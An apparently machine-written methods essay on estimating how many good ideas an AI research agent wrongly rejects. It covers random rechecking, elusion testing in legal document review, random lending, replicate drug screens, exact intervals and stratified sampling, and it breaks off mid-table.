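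The established practice closest to randomly rechecking rejected research ideas is sampling the discarded documents in a document review. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, a guide from ACEDS, an association of document-review specialists, gives a hypothetical example that uses technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software predicts which documents are relevant. A team reads a random 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and finds 5 that are relevant, which suggests with 95% confidence that the discards contain between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. If the search had already found 30,000 relevant documents, its recall (the share of all relevant documents that it found) would be between 91% and 99%. If it had found only 4,000, the same sample would put recall between 57% and 91%.

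ACEDS then calculates how large a sample the team needs in the harder case, where it has found 4,000. Suppose the team wants to show that recall is at least 75%. It can then have missed at most

4,000 / 0.75 − 4,000 ≈ 1,333

documents, or 1.33% of the discards. The team guesses that the true elusion rate is about half that, 0.65%, and needs a sample large enough for a result of 0.65% to rule out anything above 1.33%. A standard formula for confidence intervals gives 1,078 documents, of which no more than 7 may be relevant.

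In the example, the team reads its 1,078 documents and finds 3 relevant ones. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from 0.06% to 0.81%, so the search missed between 60 and 810 relevant documents. Recall is therefore between 83% (4,000/4,810) and 99% (4,000/4,060). The search passes, although the team still can't tell where between 1% and 17% the share of relevant documents it missed lies.

The team samples only the discards, because it has already read everything else. ACEDS estimates that a sample from the whole collection would need around 5,000 documents to estimate recall to within 5 percentage points, since only about 3% of them would be relevant. A research programme can save effort in the same way, because it already knows how the ideas it pursued turned out. In other respects the lawyers' task is much easier, because reading a document takes minutes and the example assumes that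 they classify every one correctly.

The elusion test in ACEDS's example ends with a pass, but in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, an American patent case, the parties fought over what to do when a test finds something. The court had appointed Philip Favro as special master, an outside expert who settles disputes about evidence. Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, issued in July 2023, describes what happened.

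Deal Genius had redone several keyword searches of its emails and handed over 54 documents. As both sides had agreed, it then read a random sample of 2,397 of its 590,706 discarded documents and found 2 that were relevant. The resulting elusion rate of 0.08% is far below 2%, Favro's example of a benchmark at which parties might agree to stop. But by June the discarded set had grown to 662,502 documents, and Favro projected that about 530 of them were relevant, roughly ten times the 54 handed over. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 70 to 2,000.

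O2COOL asked for one more keyword search of the discarded documents, based on the names of two men who were not parties to the case. It found 28 documents, all relevant. O2COOL then proposed a broader version, which matched another 50 documents, counting attachments, but Deal Genius refused to read these. It argued that the new search had no connection with the two documents in the sample, that O2COOL had missed the seven-day deadline for raising the matter, and that O2COOL could have asked for this evidence much earlier.

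Favro ordered Deal Genius to read the 50 documents. He accepted that going through more than 660,000 documents at random to find about 530 would seem disproportionate, but reading 50 was no real burden. The agreement didn't require a new search to resemble the earlier finds. O2COOL had missed the deadline, but Deal Genius had given up that objection by running the first extra search.

One of Favro's reasons for doubting the elusion test, that none of the 28 documents had appeared in the random sample, is weak. Deal Genius had sampled only 0.4% of the pile, and a sample that small would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. The two results are compatible, since the sample implied that a few hundred relevant documents were left and the keyword search found some of them.

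His argument about the contents of the discard pile was stronger. Deal Genius had exported the entire mailboxes of two people, so its discards included perhaps hundreds of thousands of emails from outside the relevant period. These emails lower the elusion rate without reducing the number of relevant documents missed. An AI agent that produces many trivial variations on its ideas would lower its false omission rate in the same way.

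The dispute would have been shorter if the parties had agreed in advance what they would have to do after a find. A research programme should settle this before its first recheck. If a rejected idea turns out to work, a sensible response is to look for others that the agent dropped for the same reason, which takes much less work than re-investigating every rejected idea. But the programme must not count successes from that search in its estimate of the miss rate, because it did not draw those ideas at random.

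### Loans granted at random

To find out whether the people it would normally refuse would repay their loans, a lender can approve some applications regardless of their scores. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans Monedo had approved in the usual way.

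The random group includes people whom Monedo would have accepted anyway, so 66% is not the default rate among refused applicants. It corresponds to the unfiltered sample of ideas in the previous section, and the same formula applies if defaults take the place of successes. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. At 20%, the default rate among refused applicants would be

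(0.66 − 0.2 × 0.39) / 0.8 ≈ 73%

and at 40% it would be 84%. So between 16% and 27% of the people Monedo refused would have repaid. They would make up somewhere between 28% and 64% of all the applicants who would have repaid, a wide range that comes entirely from not knowing the acceptance rate.

The data set doesn't give a usable acceptance rate either. It lists 18,047 refused applications, which would imply an acceptance rate of 69%. Putting that into the formula gives a default rate of 125% among refused applicants, which is impossible. Presumably the list of refusals is incomplete, or the random loans came from a different mix of applicants. A research programme would have the same problem if it logged only some of its rejected ideas, however carefully it rechecked the ones it sampled.

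Even an accurate miss rate wouldn't show that Monedo's policy was wrong. If three-quarters of a group will default, a lender is right to refuse all of them unless it can tell which ones will pay. Research may be different because one success can make up for many failures, whereas a repaid loan earns only the interest.

Random lending is expensive, and a formula that Kozodoi and colleagues use to estimate profits gives a rough idea of the cost. They assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, and that the lender loses half of what a defaulting borrower owes. A loan with a 66% chance of default then loses about $80 on average, so 1,967 of them would lose about $158,000. By the same formula, Monedo's ordinary loans would lose about $21 each. No lender could keep that up for long, so the assumed terms, which come partly from American statistics, are probably too pessimistic. Subtracting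 the loss on the same number of ordinary loans leaves about $117,000 as the extra cost of lending at random.

The lender can use this money to find out which of its cheaper methods to trust. Kozodoi and colleagues tested scoring models on accepted loans and compared the results with the models' performance on the random loans. One of their measures was AUROC, the ranking score that Schubert and colleagues used for heart patients. The AUROC estimates from accepted loans were typically off by 0.12, a serious error when the true scores were around 0.8. Kozodoi and colleagues then assigned each refused applicant an imaginary outcome, drawn at random using the default risk from the lender's own model, and averaged over many such draws. This cut the typical error to 0.01.

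They also compared nine ways of correcting the data used to build the models. Only four ranked better than ignoring refused applicants, and the worst was to assume that every refused applicant would have defaulted. Kozodoi and colleagues needed the random loans to find out which corrections helped on real applicants, and they note that very few earlier studies had such data. Research programmes could use random rechecks in the same way. An agent's scores might be good enough to fill in the outcomes of its rejected ideas, as the lender's scores were, but Si and colleagues found only weak correlations, which is a good reason to test this before relying on it.

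### Testing every compound again

Drug companies look for new medicines by testing tens of thousands of chemical compounds for some effect, such as blocking a protein, usually with one quick measurement each. They call a compound a hit if its reading passes a set limit, and retest the hits. For example, *Inhibitors of the integrase–transportin-SR2 interaction block HIV nuclear import* describes a screen of 25,608 compounds for ones that stop two proteins from binding. The researchers found 409 hits and retested those in duplicate. Retesting the hits shows which ones are false, but it can't reveal active compounds among the other 25,199.

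In *Probing the Primary Screening Efficiency by Multiple Replicate Testing*, Zhang, Wu and Sills (2005) repeatedly tested a library of about 25,000 compounds, regardless of the first result, using two methods of reading the outcome. This let them calculate how often a single test produces false positives and false negatives at different cutoffs for counting a compound as a hit. With both methods, at least 65% of hits were hits again when retested.

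The repeat rate for hits alone can't give the false-negative rate. Inferring from it that a single pass misses up to 35% of active compounds assumes that every hit is truly active and that every active compound has the same chance of passing the limit. If some active compounds pass more easily than others, the repeat rate makes the screen look better than it is. Suppose half of them pass 90% of the time and the other half only 40% of the time. One pass catches 65% of them on average, but about 75% of those it catches will pass again, because they are mostly the ones that pass easily. False hits lower the repeat rate and make the screen look worse, since inactive compounds that passed by luck seldom do so twice. To estimate the false-negative rate, somebody has to retest the compounds that failed.

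*Systematic genetics and single‐cell imaging reveal widespread morphological pleiotropy and cell‐to‐cell variability* reports error rates for a different kind of screen, one that looked for mutant strains in which an unusually large share of cells appeared abnormal. The researchers measured some strains twice under the same conditions and compared the results to estimate a false-negative rate of about 25% and a false-positive rate of 9.5%. They expected the false-negative rate to be higher because they had set a strict threshold for calling a strain abnormal.

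These figures come from disagreements between two measurements, so they include only errors that vary from one measurement to the next. If an abnormal strain looked normal in both measurements, the researchers counted it as a correct negative. The true false-negative rate could therefore be well above 25% if the method cannot detect some kinds of abnormality.

The same limitation applies to research ideas. Rerunning rejected ideas with the same agent and budget would show how often the agent drops a good idea through bad luck, such as a coding error it doesn't always make. Bad luck could account for a large share of the misses, given how much CodeScientist's results varied between runs. But reruns would not catch ideas that the agent misunderstands in the same way every time, or ideas that need a larger experiment. A programme could do some of its rechecks with the original agent and budget,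 and compare their success rate with that of the more thorough ones. The difference would show roughly how many misses come from chance and how many from the agent's judgement or budget.

### Papers and applicants who went elsewhere

Journals can learn about the papers they reject without paying for it, because researchers usually send a rejected paper to another journal. If that journal publishes it, the paper's citations give some indication of its influence. Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, followed 456 papers that the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* (JASSS) had rejected between 1997 and 2011. They could trace only 183. Of these, 11 had enough citations to have been among JASSS's ten most cited articles of their year. Rejected papers that came out in other journals had 14 citations on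 average, compared with 34 for the articles JASSS published. Casnici and colleagues concluded that JASSS had not lost many influential papers.

Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, asked researchers who had published in 146 ecology journals which journals had previously rejected those papers, and got 10,580 usable replies. Among rejected papers that ended up in less prominent journals, 3.8% collected more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. Of all rejected papers, 9.2% became high-impact in the journal that eventually published them, defined as being in the top tenth for citations. Paine and Fox consider both figures low error rates. The second is less reassuring than it looks, because about 10% of all papers are high-impact by that definition.

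The evidence is mixed. Paine and Fox cite two other studies which found that papers got more citations if another journal had rejected them first, though the difference was tiny in the larger study. *A meta-evaluation of scientific research proposals* (2010) compared the publication records of successful and unsuccessful grant applicants, using 671 applications in the social sciences and 668 in the life sciences. Successful applicants did better on average in both fields, but the most eminent of the rejected applicants had a higher citation impact than the successful ones.

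The two grant results are consistent. If funders reject many more people than they fund, the best of the rejected will probably outdo the average winner even when the funders choose well. In the invented programme of the first section, comparing the 18 misses with the average pursued idea would make the agent look hopeless, although it chose well. Comparing the best rejected applicants with the average winner shows that some strong applicants lost out, but not how common this was.

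Missing cases are a harder problem for follow-ups of papers. Casnici and colleagues could not find 273 of their 456 rejected papers. If none of those became highly cited, the share of rejected papers that would have reached the top ten is 2.4%, and if they did as well as the others, it is 6%. It could be as high as 62%. The share is presumably near the low end, because highly cited papers are easy to find. However, Casnici and colleagues searched by title and author, so they could have missed papers that the authors had thoroughly rewritten, and some of those may have become the best. They also review earlier follow-ups of medical journals, which typically found that 56% to 72% of rejected papers had appeared elsewhere.

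Paine and Fox had no unpublished papers in their sample, because they contacted only authors who had eventually published. They argue that this makes journals look worse than they are, assuming that the papers nobody published were the weakest. That is plausible, but an abandoned paper has no citations partly because a journal rejected it. A rejection is a miss if the paper would have done well had the journal accepted it, and a follow-up can't measure that even for the papers it finds. Authors may improve a rejected paper with the reviewers' advice before it appears, often in a less prominent journal where fewer people will see it. The improvements raise the number of apparent misses and the smaller audience lowers it, so it isn't clear whether the follow-ups find too many misses or too few.

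The people who try again also differ from those who give up. Among researchers who came close to the funding line for an early-career grant and later applied for another grant, the narrow losers had better-cited papers between the two applications than the narrow winners. But data from 14 funding programmes showed no clear difference in citations after the first decision when everyone near the line was counted, including those who never applied again. The most likely explanation is that losers were more inclined to reapply if their work was going well. A study of reapplicants alone would then compare the most successful losers with a more ordinary group of winners, which could make an early failure look beneficial.

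The wrongly rejected ideas in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* are a similarly favourable selection, because other researchers had chosen to carry them out. Most ideas that an agent drops have no author to pursue them elsewhere, so waiting for them to reappear would provide almost no evidence. Conferences have used a better design for papers, in which two committees independently review the same submissions, although the second committee gives only another opinion, not a result.

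## How many rejected ideas must be re-investigated to estimate the rate?

The lawyers in ACEDS's example could approve their search after reading about 1% of the documents it had discarded. A research programme with only a few successes has to recheck a much larger share of its rejected ideas before it can approve its rejections. To see why, suppose that a recheck always gets the right answer and that every rejected idea is equally likely to be selected.

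### From the sample to the whole pile

Call the number of rejected ideas R, the number of rechecks n, and the number of misses they find x. Each idea's inclusion probability is n/R, so the scaled-up total described earlier becomes

estimated misses = x × R/n

The estimated false omission rate is just x/n, and putting it into the first section's formula gives the estimated false-negative rate.

DeepScientist found 21 advances and left about 3,900 ideas untested, according to round numbers from Weng and colleagues. If we treat the untested ideas as the reject pile and assume a false omission rate of 0.5%, the pile would contain 19.5 misses, nearly as many as the advances found, and the false-negative rate would be 48%.

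Now suppose that a team rechecks 300 of the 3,900, the same number of ideas as Weng and colleagues tested without selection. Each miss it finds counts as 13. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but a single sample can be a long way off. Its variance is

variance of estimated misses = R² × f(1 − f)/n × (R − n)/(R − 1)

where f is the true false omission rate. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, derive these formulas for checking software that classifies patients from their medical records. The last factor is the finite-population correction, which accounts for the fact that the team never draws the same idea twice. It is close to 1 for a small sample and falls to 0 when the team has rechecked the whole pile and has nothing left to estimate.

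With 300 rechecks and a false omission rate of 0.5%, the estimated number of misses has a standard deviation of about 15, while the true number is about 20. The finite population correction reduces the standard deviation by only 4%.

If misses are rare, the variance of the estimated number of misses is roughly M(1 − p)/p, where M is the number of misses among the rejected ideas and p is the share of rejected ideas that the team rechecks. For a given M, the variance depends on that share and hardly at all on how many ideas were rejected. Opinion polls are different, because a sample of a thousand people is about as informative about a large country as about a small one.

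The table shows possible results of 300 rechecks. The figures in the second column apply if the pile contains exactly 20 misses, which would make the true false-negative rate 49%. The 95% intervals are exact intervals, which the next part explains.

| Misses found | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated false-negative rate | 95% interval for misses | 95% interval for false-negative rate |
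|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0 to 45 | 0 to 68% |
| 1 | 34% | 13 | 38% | 1 to 69 | 5 to 77% |
| 2 | 27% | 26 | 55% | 4 to 90 | 16 to 81% |
| 3 | 13% | 39 | 65% | 9 to 110 | 30 to 84% |

One extra miss can move the estimated false-negative rate from 0% to 38%. The estimates also average 41% when the true rate is 49%, even though the estimated number of misses is right on average. This happens because overestimating the misses raises the false-negative rate by less than underestimating them by the same amount lowers it.

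A team can use the variance to choose its sample size. Near the values in this example, an error of one in the estimated number of misses changes the estimated false-negative rate by about 1.3 percentage points. The team would need about 910 rechecks to estimate the rate to within 20 percentage points either way, and about 2,150, more than half of the rejected ideas, to estimate it to within 10.

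### When the sample finds nothing

The variance formula is useless when no recheck succeeds. Nobody knows the true f, so people use the estimate x/n instead, and if x is 0, the estimated variance is also 0. It then appears certain that the agent made no mistakes.

An exact interval avoids this. To calculate one, a statistician goes through every possible number of misses and keeps those that could plausibly have produced the sample. If the pile contains M misses, the chance that n rechecks find none of them is

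(1 − n/R) × (1 − n/(R − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(R − M + 1))

The team rechecked 300 of the 3,900 ideas and found no misses. The chance of this result is 5.1% if there are 37 misses among the 3,900 and 4.7% if there are 38. The cutoff for 95% confidence is 5%, so the team can rule out 38 misses but not 37. With 21 known advances, 37 misses would make the false-negative rate 64%, meaning the system would have rejected 37 of its 58 good ideas.

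No statistical method can rule out 37 misses with 95% confidence when 300 rechecks find none. If there were 37, the rechecks would have a slightly more than 5% chance of finding none, so a method that ruled out 37 after that result would be wrong more than 5% of the time.

The table's first row gives 45 rather than 37 because its intervals allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end, as the formula in Tang and colleagues does. A team that cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% there and get 37. It has to decide this before seeing the results, because switching afterwards to whichever limit looks better would raise the error rate above the stated 5%. For samples that find misses, *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) describes exact intervals with the smallest possible average size, which can be shorter than the ones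 in the table.

There is also a shortcut, called the rule of three. If the pile is large compared with the sample, the chance of finding nothing is about (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

f = 3/n

so 300 rechecks that find nothing put the false omission rate below about 1%. One per cent of 3,900 is 39, close to the exact 37. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that works for other confidence levels too. In this example, the exact limit would be 28 misses at 90% confidence and 57 at 99%.

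Drug-safety specialists use the rule of three when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The same could happen with rejected ideas if people read the upper limit as an estimate of the error rate. If 30 rechecks find no wrong rejections, the upper limit is about 10%, mostly because there were so few rechecks.

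The rule also ignores the finite-population correction, which matters more as the sample approaches the whole pile. *Missing data as data* uses burglaries as an example. If 99% of a city's residents say they haven't been burgled, we can be much more confident that burglaries are rare than if only 10% have said so. The exact formula includes the correction.

### Bad selection is easier to detect than good selection

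Suppose DeepScientist's scores were worthless, so its untested ideas were as good as its tested ones. About 1.9% of the tested ideas were advances, so the pile would contain about 74 misses. A sample of 300, less than a tenth of the pile, would find between five and six of them on average and would have about one chance in 400 of finding none. Finding none would therefore be strong evidence that the scores help. If the sample found six misses, the exact 95% interval would start at 31 misses in the pile, which is a false-negative rate of at least 60%.

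Showing that few good ideas were lost is much harder. To show that the false-negative rate is below 20%, the team has to rule out six or more misses, because six misses and 21 successes give a rate of 6/27, or 22%. If there were six misses, a sample of 300 rejected ideas would include none of them about 62% of the time. To rule them out at 95% confidence, the team would have to recheck 1,532 ideas and find no misses. The next table gives the same calculation for other targets.

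| False-negative rate to show | Most misses allowed | Rechecks needed, all finding nothing | Share of pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 20 | 518 | 13% |
| Below 33.3% | 10 | 929 | 24% |
| Below 20% | 5 | 1,532 | 39% |
| Below 10% | 2 | 2,463 | 63% |
| Below 5% | 1 | 3,028 | 78% |

At DeepScientist's average of about 18 GPU hours per test, 1,532 rechecks would take about 28,000 GPU hours, more than the original project used in total. This estimate assumes that a recheck uses no more compute than an ordinary test.

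Even then, a good agent would usually fail. Suppose the pile contains only three misses, so the true false-negative rate is 12.5%, well below the 20% target. The team would have a 22% chance of finding none of them in 1,532 rechecks. In the other 78% of cases, the team would find at least one and could no longer show that the rate is below 20%. A plan that allows for one find would require rechecking about 58% of the pile.

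Lawyers face this problem with accept-on-zero testing, in which they approve a document search only if a sample of the discarded documents contains nothing relevant. The test requires far less reading than a proper estimate. But Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* calculates that when a search is required to find at least 70% of the relevant documents, it has to find more than about 94% before it is more likely to pass than fail. Dimm considers the test useless for this reason. He also points out that one borderline document can change the result, and a single disputed recheck could likewise change the result of a test of rejected ideas.

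ACEDS's lawyers could check only 1% because their search had found so many relevant documents that it could miss over a thousand more and still meet their 75% target. To meet the same target, the team with 21 successes can allow only seven misses, so it would need to recheck 1,218 ideas, or 31% of the pile, and find no wrong rejections.

A larger research programme would need to recheck a smaller share of its rejected ideas. If DeepScientist had been ten times as large, with 210 advances and 39,000 rejected ideas, it could have missed 52 others and kept its miss rate below 20%. Ruling out 53 or more misses would take about 2,140 rechecks that find nothing. That is 40% more rechecks than at its actual size, but only 5.5% of the 39,000 rejected ideas.

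### Standard corrections with few misses

Medical researchers have faced the same difficulty when correcting for verification bias. The Begg and Greenes correction, described earlier, scales up the verified patients much as the estimate above scales up the rechecks. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, tested how this correction performs when the verified patients include very few false negatives, the medical equivalent of misses.

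Cronin and Vickers begin with an invented screening programme for cancer. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and biopsies of 75 of these find 50 cancers. Doctors also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find five cancers. After correction for the patients who had no biopsy, the scan's false-negative rate is 43%. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the rate would have been 23%. With one it would have been 13%, and with none it would have been zero. Cronin and Vickers argue that no robust method should give such different answers because one patient in 500 had a different result.

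They then simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. The screening test had a true AUROC of 0.75 (the ranking score used in the heart and loan studies). About a tenth of the people got the definitive test, and their chance of getting it depended only on their screening result, so the correction's main assumption was true by design. The corrected AUROC still ranged from 0.550, barely better than guessing, to 0.852 in five repetitions. Among the people who got the definitive test, between zero and four of those with below-median screening results had the disease.

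Across 2,000 repetitions, the corrected AUROC averaged close to 0.75, but the middle 95% of the results ranged from 0.577 to 0.860. If everyone had received the definitive test, the range would have been 0.728 to 0.774. Cronin and Vickers estimate that the study of 5,000 people was about as precise as a study of 100 people who all received the definitive test. The 95% confidence intervals were also too narrow and contained the true value only 77% of the time.

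Verifying more people with the definitive test helped mainly because it found more false negatives, so a large number of checks is not enough if they find almost none. When Cronin and Vickers verified 60% of the people in their original simulation, the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. When they still verified 60% but included hardly anyone with a low test result, that figure fell to 67%. It was 93% again when they verified only 10% but spread the checks more evenly across the test results.

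Published studies have had this problem too. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a test for human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. The study found no false negatives, and its corrected estimate was that the test caught every case. A single false negative would have lowered that estimate to 70%. By contrast, a study of heart scans found 32 false negatives and estimated that the scans caught 65% of cases. That estimate would have been 68% with 25 false negatives and 62% with 40.

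The smaller heart-scan dataset discussed earlier is closer to the first case because it contains only five false negatives. Arifin and Yusof's 95% interval for the accuracy of a negative scan implies that between 2% and 21% of patients with negative scans were ill. Scaling this up gives a false-negative rate of about 4% to 29%, compared with the single figure of 18% given earlier.

At a false omission rate of 0.5%, a programme like DeepScientist would need to recheck about 6,400 rejected ideas to find 32 misses. It has only 3,900, which would include about 20 misses, so it should report an exact interval alongside any estimate.

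### Stopping early without misleading anyone

Rechecks take days or weeks, so a team will see some results long before it finishes. It may want to stop early if the answer is already clear, or continue if it isn't. Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this, because their 5% error rate applies to one look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance.

Suppose a team rechecks 300 rejected ideas each month from a new pile of 3,900, and that 38 ideas in each pile were rejected wrongly. In any one month, the team has a 4.7% chance of finding none of them and incorrectly concluding that there are fewer than 38. If it continues for up to a year and reports the first month in which it finds none, its chance of making this mistake is 44%.

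*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) provides intervals that stay valid however often the team checks the results. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each result, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true value. The team can stop at any point, for any reason, and report the latest interval.

In their method for yes-or-no outcomes, the team gives a starting weight to every possible number of misses in the pile before the first recheck. After each result, it updates the weights by Bayes's rule, so that numbers that made the result more likely gain weight and the others lose it. It rules out any number whose weight has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value or less.

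The team has at most a 5% chance of ever ruling out the true number of misses this way. For the true number, the starting weight divided by the current weight behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game without being able to go into debt. Such a gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The 5% limit holds for any starting weights, provided the team chooses them before seeing the data and gives every possible number some weight.

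The choice of starting weights does affect how wide the intervals are. With equal weights for every number of misses from 0 to 3,900, up to 107 misses remain possible after 300 rechecks that find none, compared with 37 for a sample of fixed size. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend equal weights for people with no idea what to expect. But a programme whose pursued ideas succeed only 2% of the time has good reason to expect few misses. If it chooses weights that favour low numbers, with an average of 13 misses, the limit is 45. With those weights, ruling out six or more misses would take about 2,240 rechecks that find none, compared with 1,532 for a sample of fixed size.

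That is hard to justify if the team expects to run the full sample anyway, but easier when the answer might become clear early. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give an example in which 61 draws from an urn of 650 green balls and 350 red ones are enough to conclude that green is the majority. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) notes that tight intervals of this kind can also speed up decisions in election audits. For rejected ideas, early stopping is most likely to help when the agent's selection is very bad, because misses then turn up quickly.

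Another approach is to fix a few stopping points in advance. Dimm's replacement for accept-on-zero testing starts with a random sample of 25 relevant documents from the whole collection. The search passes if it found at least 24 of them and fails if it found 14 or fewer. Otherwise, the lawyers enlarge the sample to 50, and if necessary to 100, 200 and then 400, with new limits at each stage. Dimm chose the limits so that the chance of a wrong decision is at most 2.5% if the search actually found less than 70% or more than 80% of all relevant documents. On average, the test needs a sample of about 50 for a search that finds 90% of relevant documents, and 272 for one that finds 75%.

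Dimm's numbers won't work for a small research programme. If DeepScientist had 21 advances and 20 misses, a random sample containing 25 successful ideas would include about 61% of all its ideas, roughly 2,400 of them rejected ones. The programme could still follow Dimm's principle of choosing the stopping points and limits together to control the error rate of the whole procedure.

### Adding up the months

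A programme that can do only a few rechecks each month can pool them across months. For each month, it estimates the total misses by multiplying the misses it found by the number of rejected ideas and dividing by the number of rechecks, then adds up these estimates. If it draws each month's sample independently, it can add up the variances too. It then calculates the false-negative rate for the whole period from the total estimated misses and the total successes.

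Suppose the 3,900 ideas had arrived evenly over a year, at 325 a month, and the team had rechecked 25 each month. If the team found no misses in one month, there could still be up to 35 among that month's 325 ideas, so one month's result is almost worthless by itself. But the twelve months together are as informative as a single sample of 300. If the team found no misses in any of them, there could be at most 37 in the whole year.

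If the programme rechecks a different share of the ideas each month, it has to scale up each month's misses separately. Say it rechecks 50 of 100 ideas in January and finds two misses, then rechecks 50 of 1,000 in February and finds none. The correct estimate is four misses across both months. Treating the 100 rechecks as one sample from 1,100 ideas would give 22.

Combining months also complicates early stopping, because the method described by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas requires a fixed list. The team can solve this by closing the list of rejected ideas at the end of each period, shuffling it and rechecking the ideas in that order. It can then stop at any point, and the ideas rechecked so far will still be a random sample of that period's list.

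The combined rate is an average over the whole period, so it can hide a change. If a new model replaces the old one in June, the figure for the year mixes the two models' rates. The programme can use only the rechecks since June, but the smaller sample gives a wider interval. If the agent changes every few months, there may never be enough rechecks of any one version to show that its false-negative rate is low, although a few hundred could still show that it is very high.

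## Which rejected ideas should be drawn?

The sample sizes so far assume that a team has a complete list of rejected ideas and is equally likely to draw each one. Real lists omit some ideas and repeat others many times. Drawing every idea with equal probability can also waste rechecks on ideas that almost certainly don't work.

### Ideas that never reach the log

A team can draw only from ideas that somebody wrote down. This list, called the sampling frame, omits any idea that an agent considered and dropped while reasoning. In the laboratory described in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*, each new batch began with ten proposing agents, and the laboratory stopped the remaining agents once five proposals had arrived. Each agent had instructions to return only the strongest idea it reached, so the laboratory's 75 recorded rejections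 exclude every candidate that a proposer discarded by itself.

An estimate based on the log covers only recorded rejections. Unrecorded rejections can add misses but no successes, so the false-negative rate for all the ideas the agent considered is at least as high as the rate for the log. Suppose again that DeepScientist's roughly 3,900 untested ideas contained 19.5 misses, which makes the false-negative rate 48%. If the system had also considered 10,000 ideas without recording them, and one in a thousand of those would have worked, the rate would be 58%.

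A usable log entry should describe the idea in enough detail for a different team to carry it out. It should also give the reason for the rejection, the score and the version of the agent that gave it, and the budget already spent, including whether any experiment finished or crashed. The reason and the score let the team sort the rejected ideas before drawing from them. The quantum-spin laboratory recorded reasons well. Its principal investigator gave them in writing with each verdict, so the researchers could later sort all 75 rejections by the decisive objection.

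Logging more ideas isn't always better, because an agent told to record every passing thought would probably pad the list with hopeless ones, much as irrelevant emails padded Deal Genius's discards. Such padding affects the false omission rate much more than the false-negative rate. To compare one period with another, a programme should keep its logging rule fixed. It should also close the list before the draw so that nobody can change it afterwards.

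### Ten versions of one idea

Most of the fresh proposals in the quantum-spin laboratory were versions of a few recurring ideas, and CodeScientist's 2,000 ideas were also full of near copies. If one version fails because the underlying mechanism doesn't work, the others will fail too, so rechecking them adds very little. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two versions of an idea, then rechecking m versions is worth about as much as rechecking

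m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated ideas. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.9, that comes to 1.1. A team that rechecked ten versions each of 30 ideas and found nothing would have done 300 rechecks with the information of about 33. By the rule of three, it could put the false omission rate below roughly 9%, when it might have believed it had shown 1%.

The team should therefore group the rejected ideas into families and draw families instead of individual ideas. The choice of unit affects the result as well as its precision. Suppose a pile of 1,000 rejected ideas contains 20 families of 30 versions each and 400 unrelated ideas, and the only wrong rejections are the 30 versions in one family. If the programme had 10 successes, all unrelated, its false-negative rate would be 30/40, or 75%, counted by ideas and 1/11, or 9%, counted by families. The second figure is closer to what most people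 want to know, which is how many separate discoveries the programme lost. The programme must also count its successes by family, so that successes and wrong rejections are measured in the same unit.

Someone has to decide which ideas are versions of each other and so belong to the same family, and a broad definition can hide misses. The quantum-spin laboratory had a separate step that grouped proposals by central mechanism and kept one from each group. Its accepted proposal differed from a rejected one mainly in replacing an approximation, so grouping by mechanism might well have put the two together. If a team rechecks one randomly chosen version from a family and it fails, a better version may still work. A reasonable compromise is to fix the families before the draw and recheck the highest-scoring version in each family drawn, perhaps adding a randomly chosen second version for the largest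 families. A miss then means a family in which at least one version chosen by this rule would have worked.

### Giving some rejections a better chance

Ideas that narrowly failed are probably more likely to be misses than ideas that scored near zero. The prostate trial showed a similar pattern. A team can therefore divide the pile into strata by score and sample each at its own rate. Each miss found in a stratum of R ideas still counts as R/n misses, where n is now the number of ideas rechecked in that stratum. The team then adds up the estimates from all the strata.

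Suppose 400 of 3,900 rejected ideas were narrow rejections with a 3% false omission rate, and the other 3,500 had a rate of 0.1%. The pile then holds about 15.5 misses, 12 of them among the narrow rejections. With 300 rechecks drawn from the whole pile, the estimated total has a standard error of 13.6. In 1934, four years before his theory of double sampling, Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of checks so as to make this error as small as possible. Each stratum should get a share in proportion to

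R × √(f(1 − f))

where f is the stratum's own false omission rate. This is 68 for the narrow rejections and 111 for the others, so the narrow rejections get 114 of the 300 rechecks, although they make up only a tenth of the pile. The standard error falls to 9.6. A team drawing from the whole pile would need about 560 rechecks to do as well.

That gain depends on the team guessing the two rates correctly before it starts. The table shows what happens if the team guesses wrong and the pile still holds 15.5 misses. "Proportional" means that each stratum's share of the rechecks equals its share of the ideas.

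| Design | Rechecks (narrow / other) | Standard error if the guess is right | If both strata have the same rate | If every miss is among the others | Misses still possible if nothing is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pile | about 31 / 269 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 37 |
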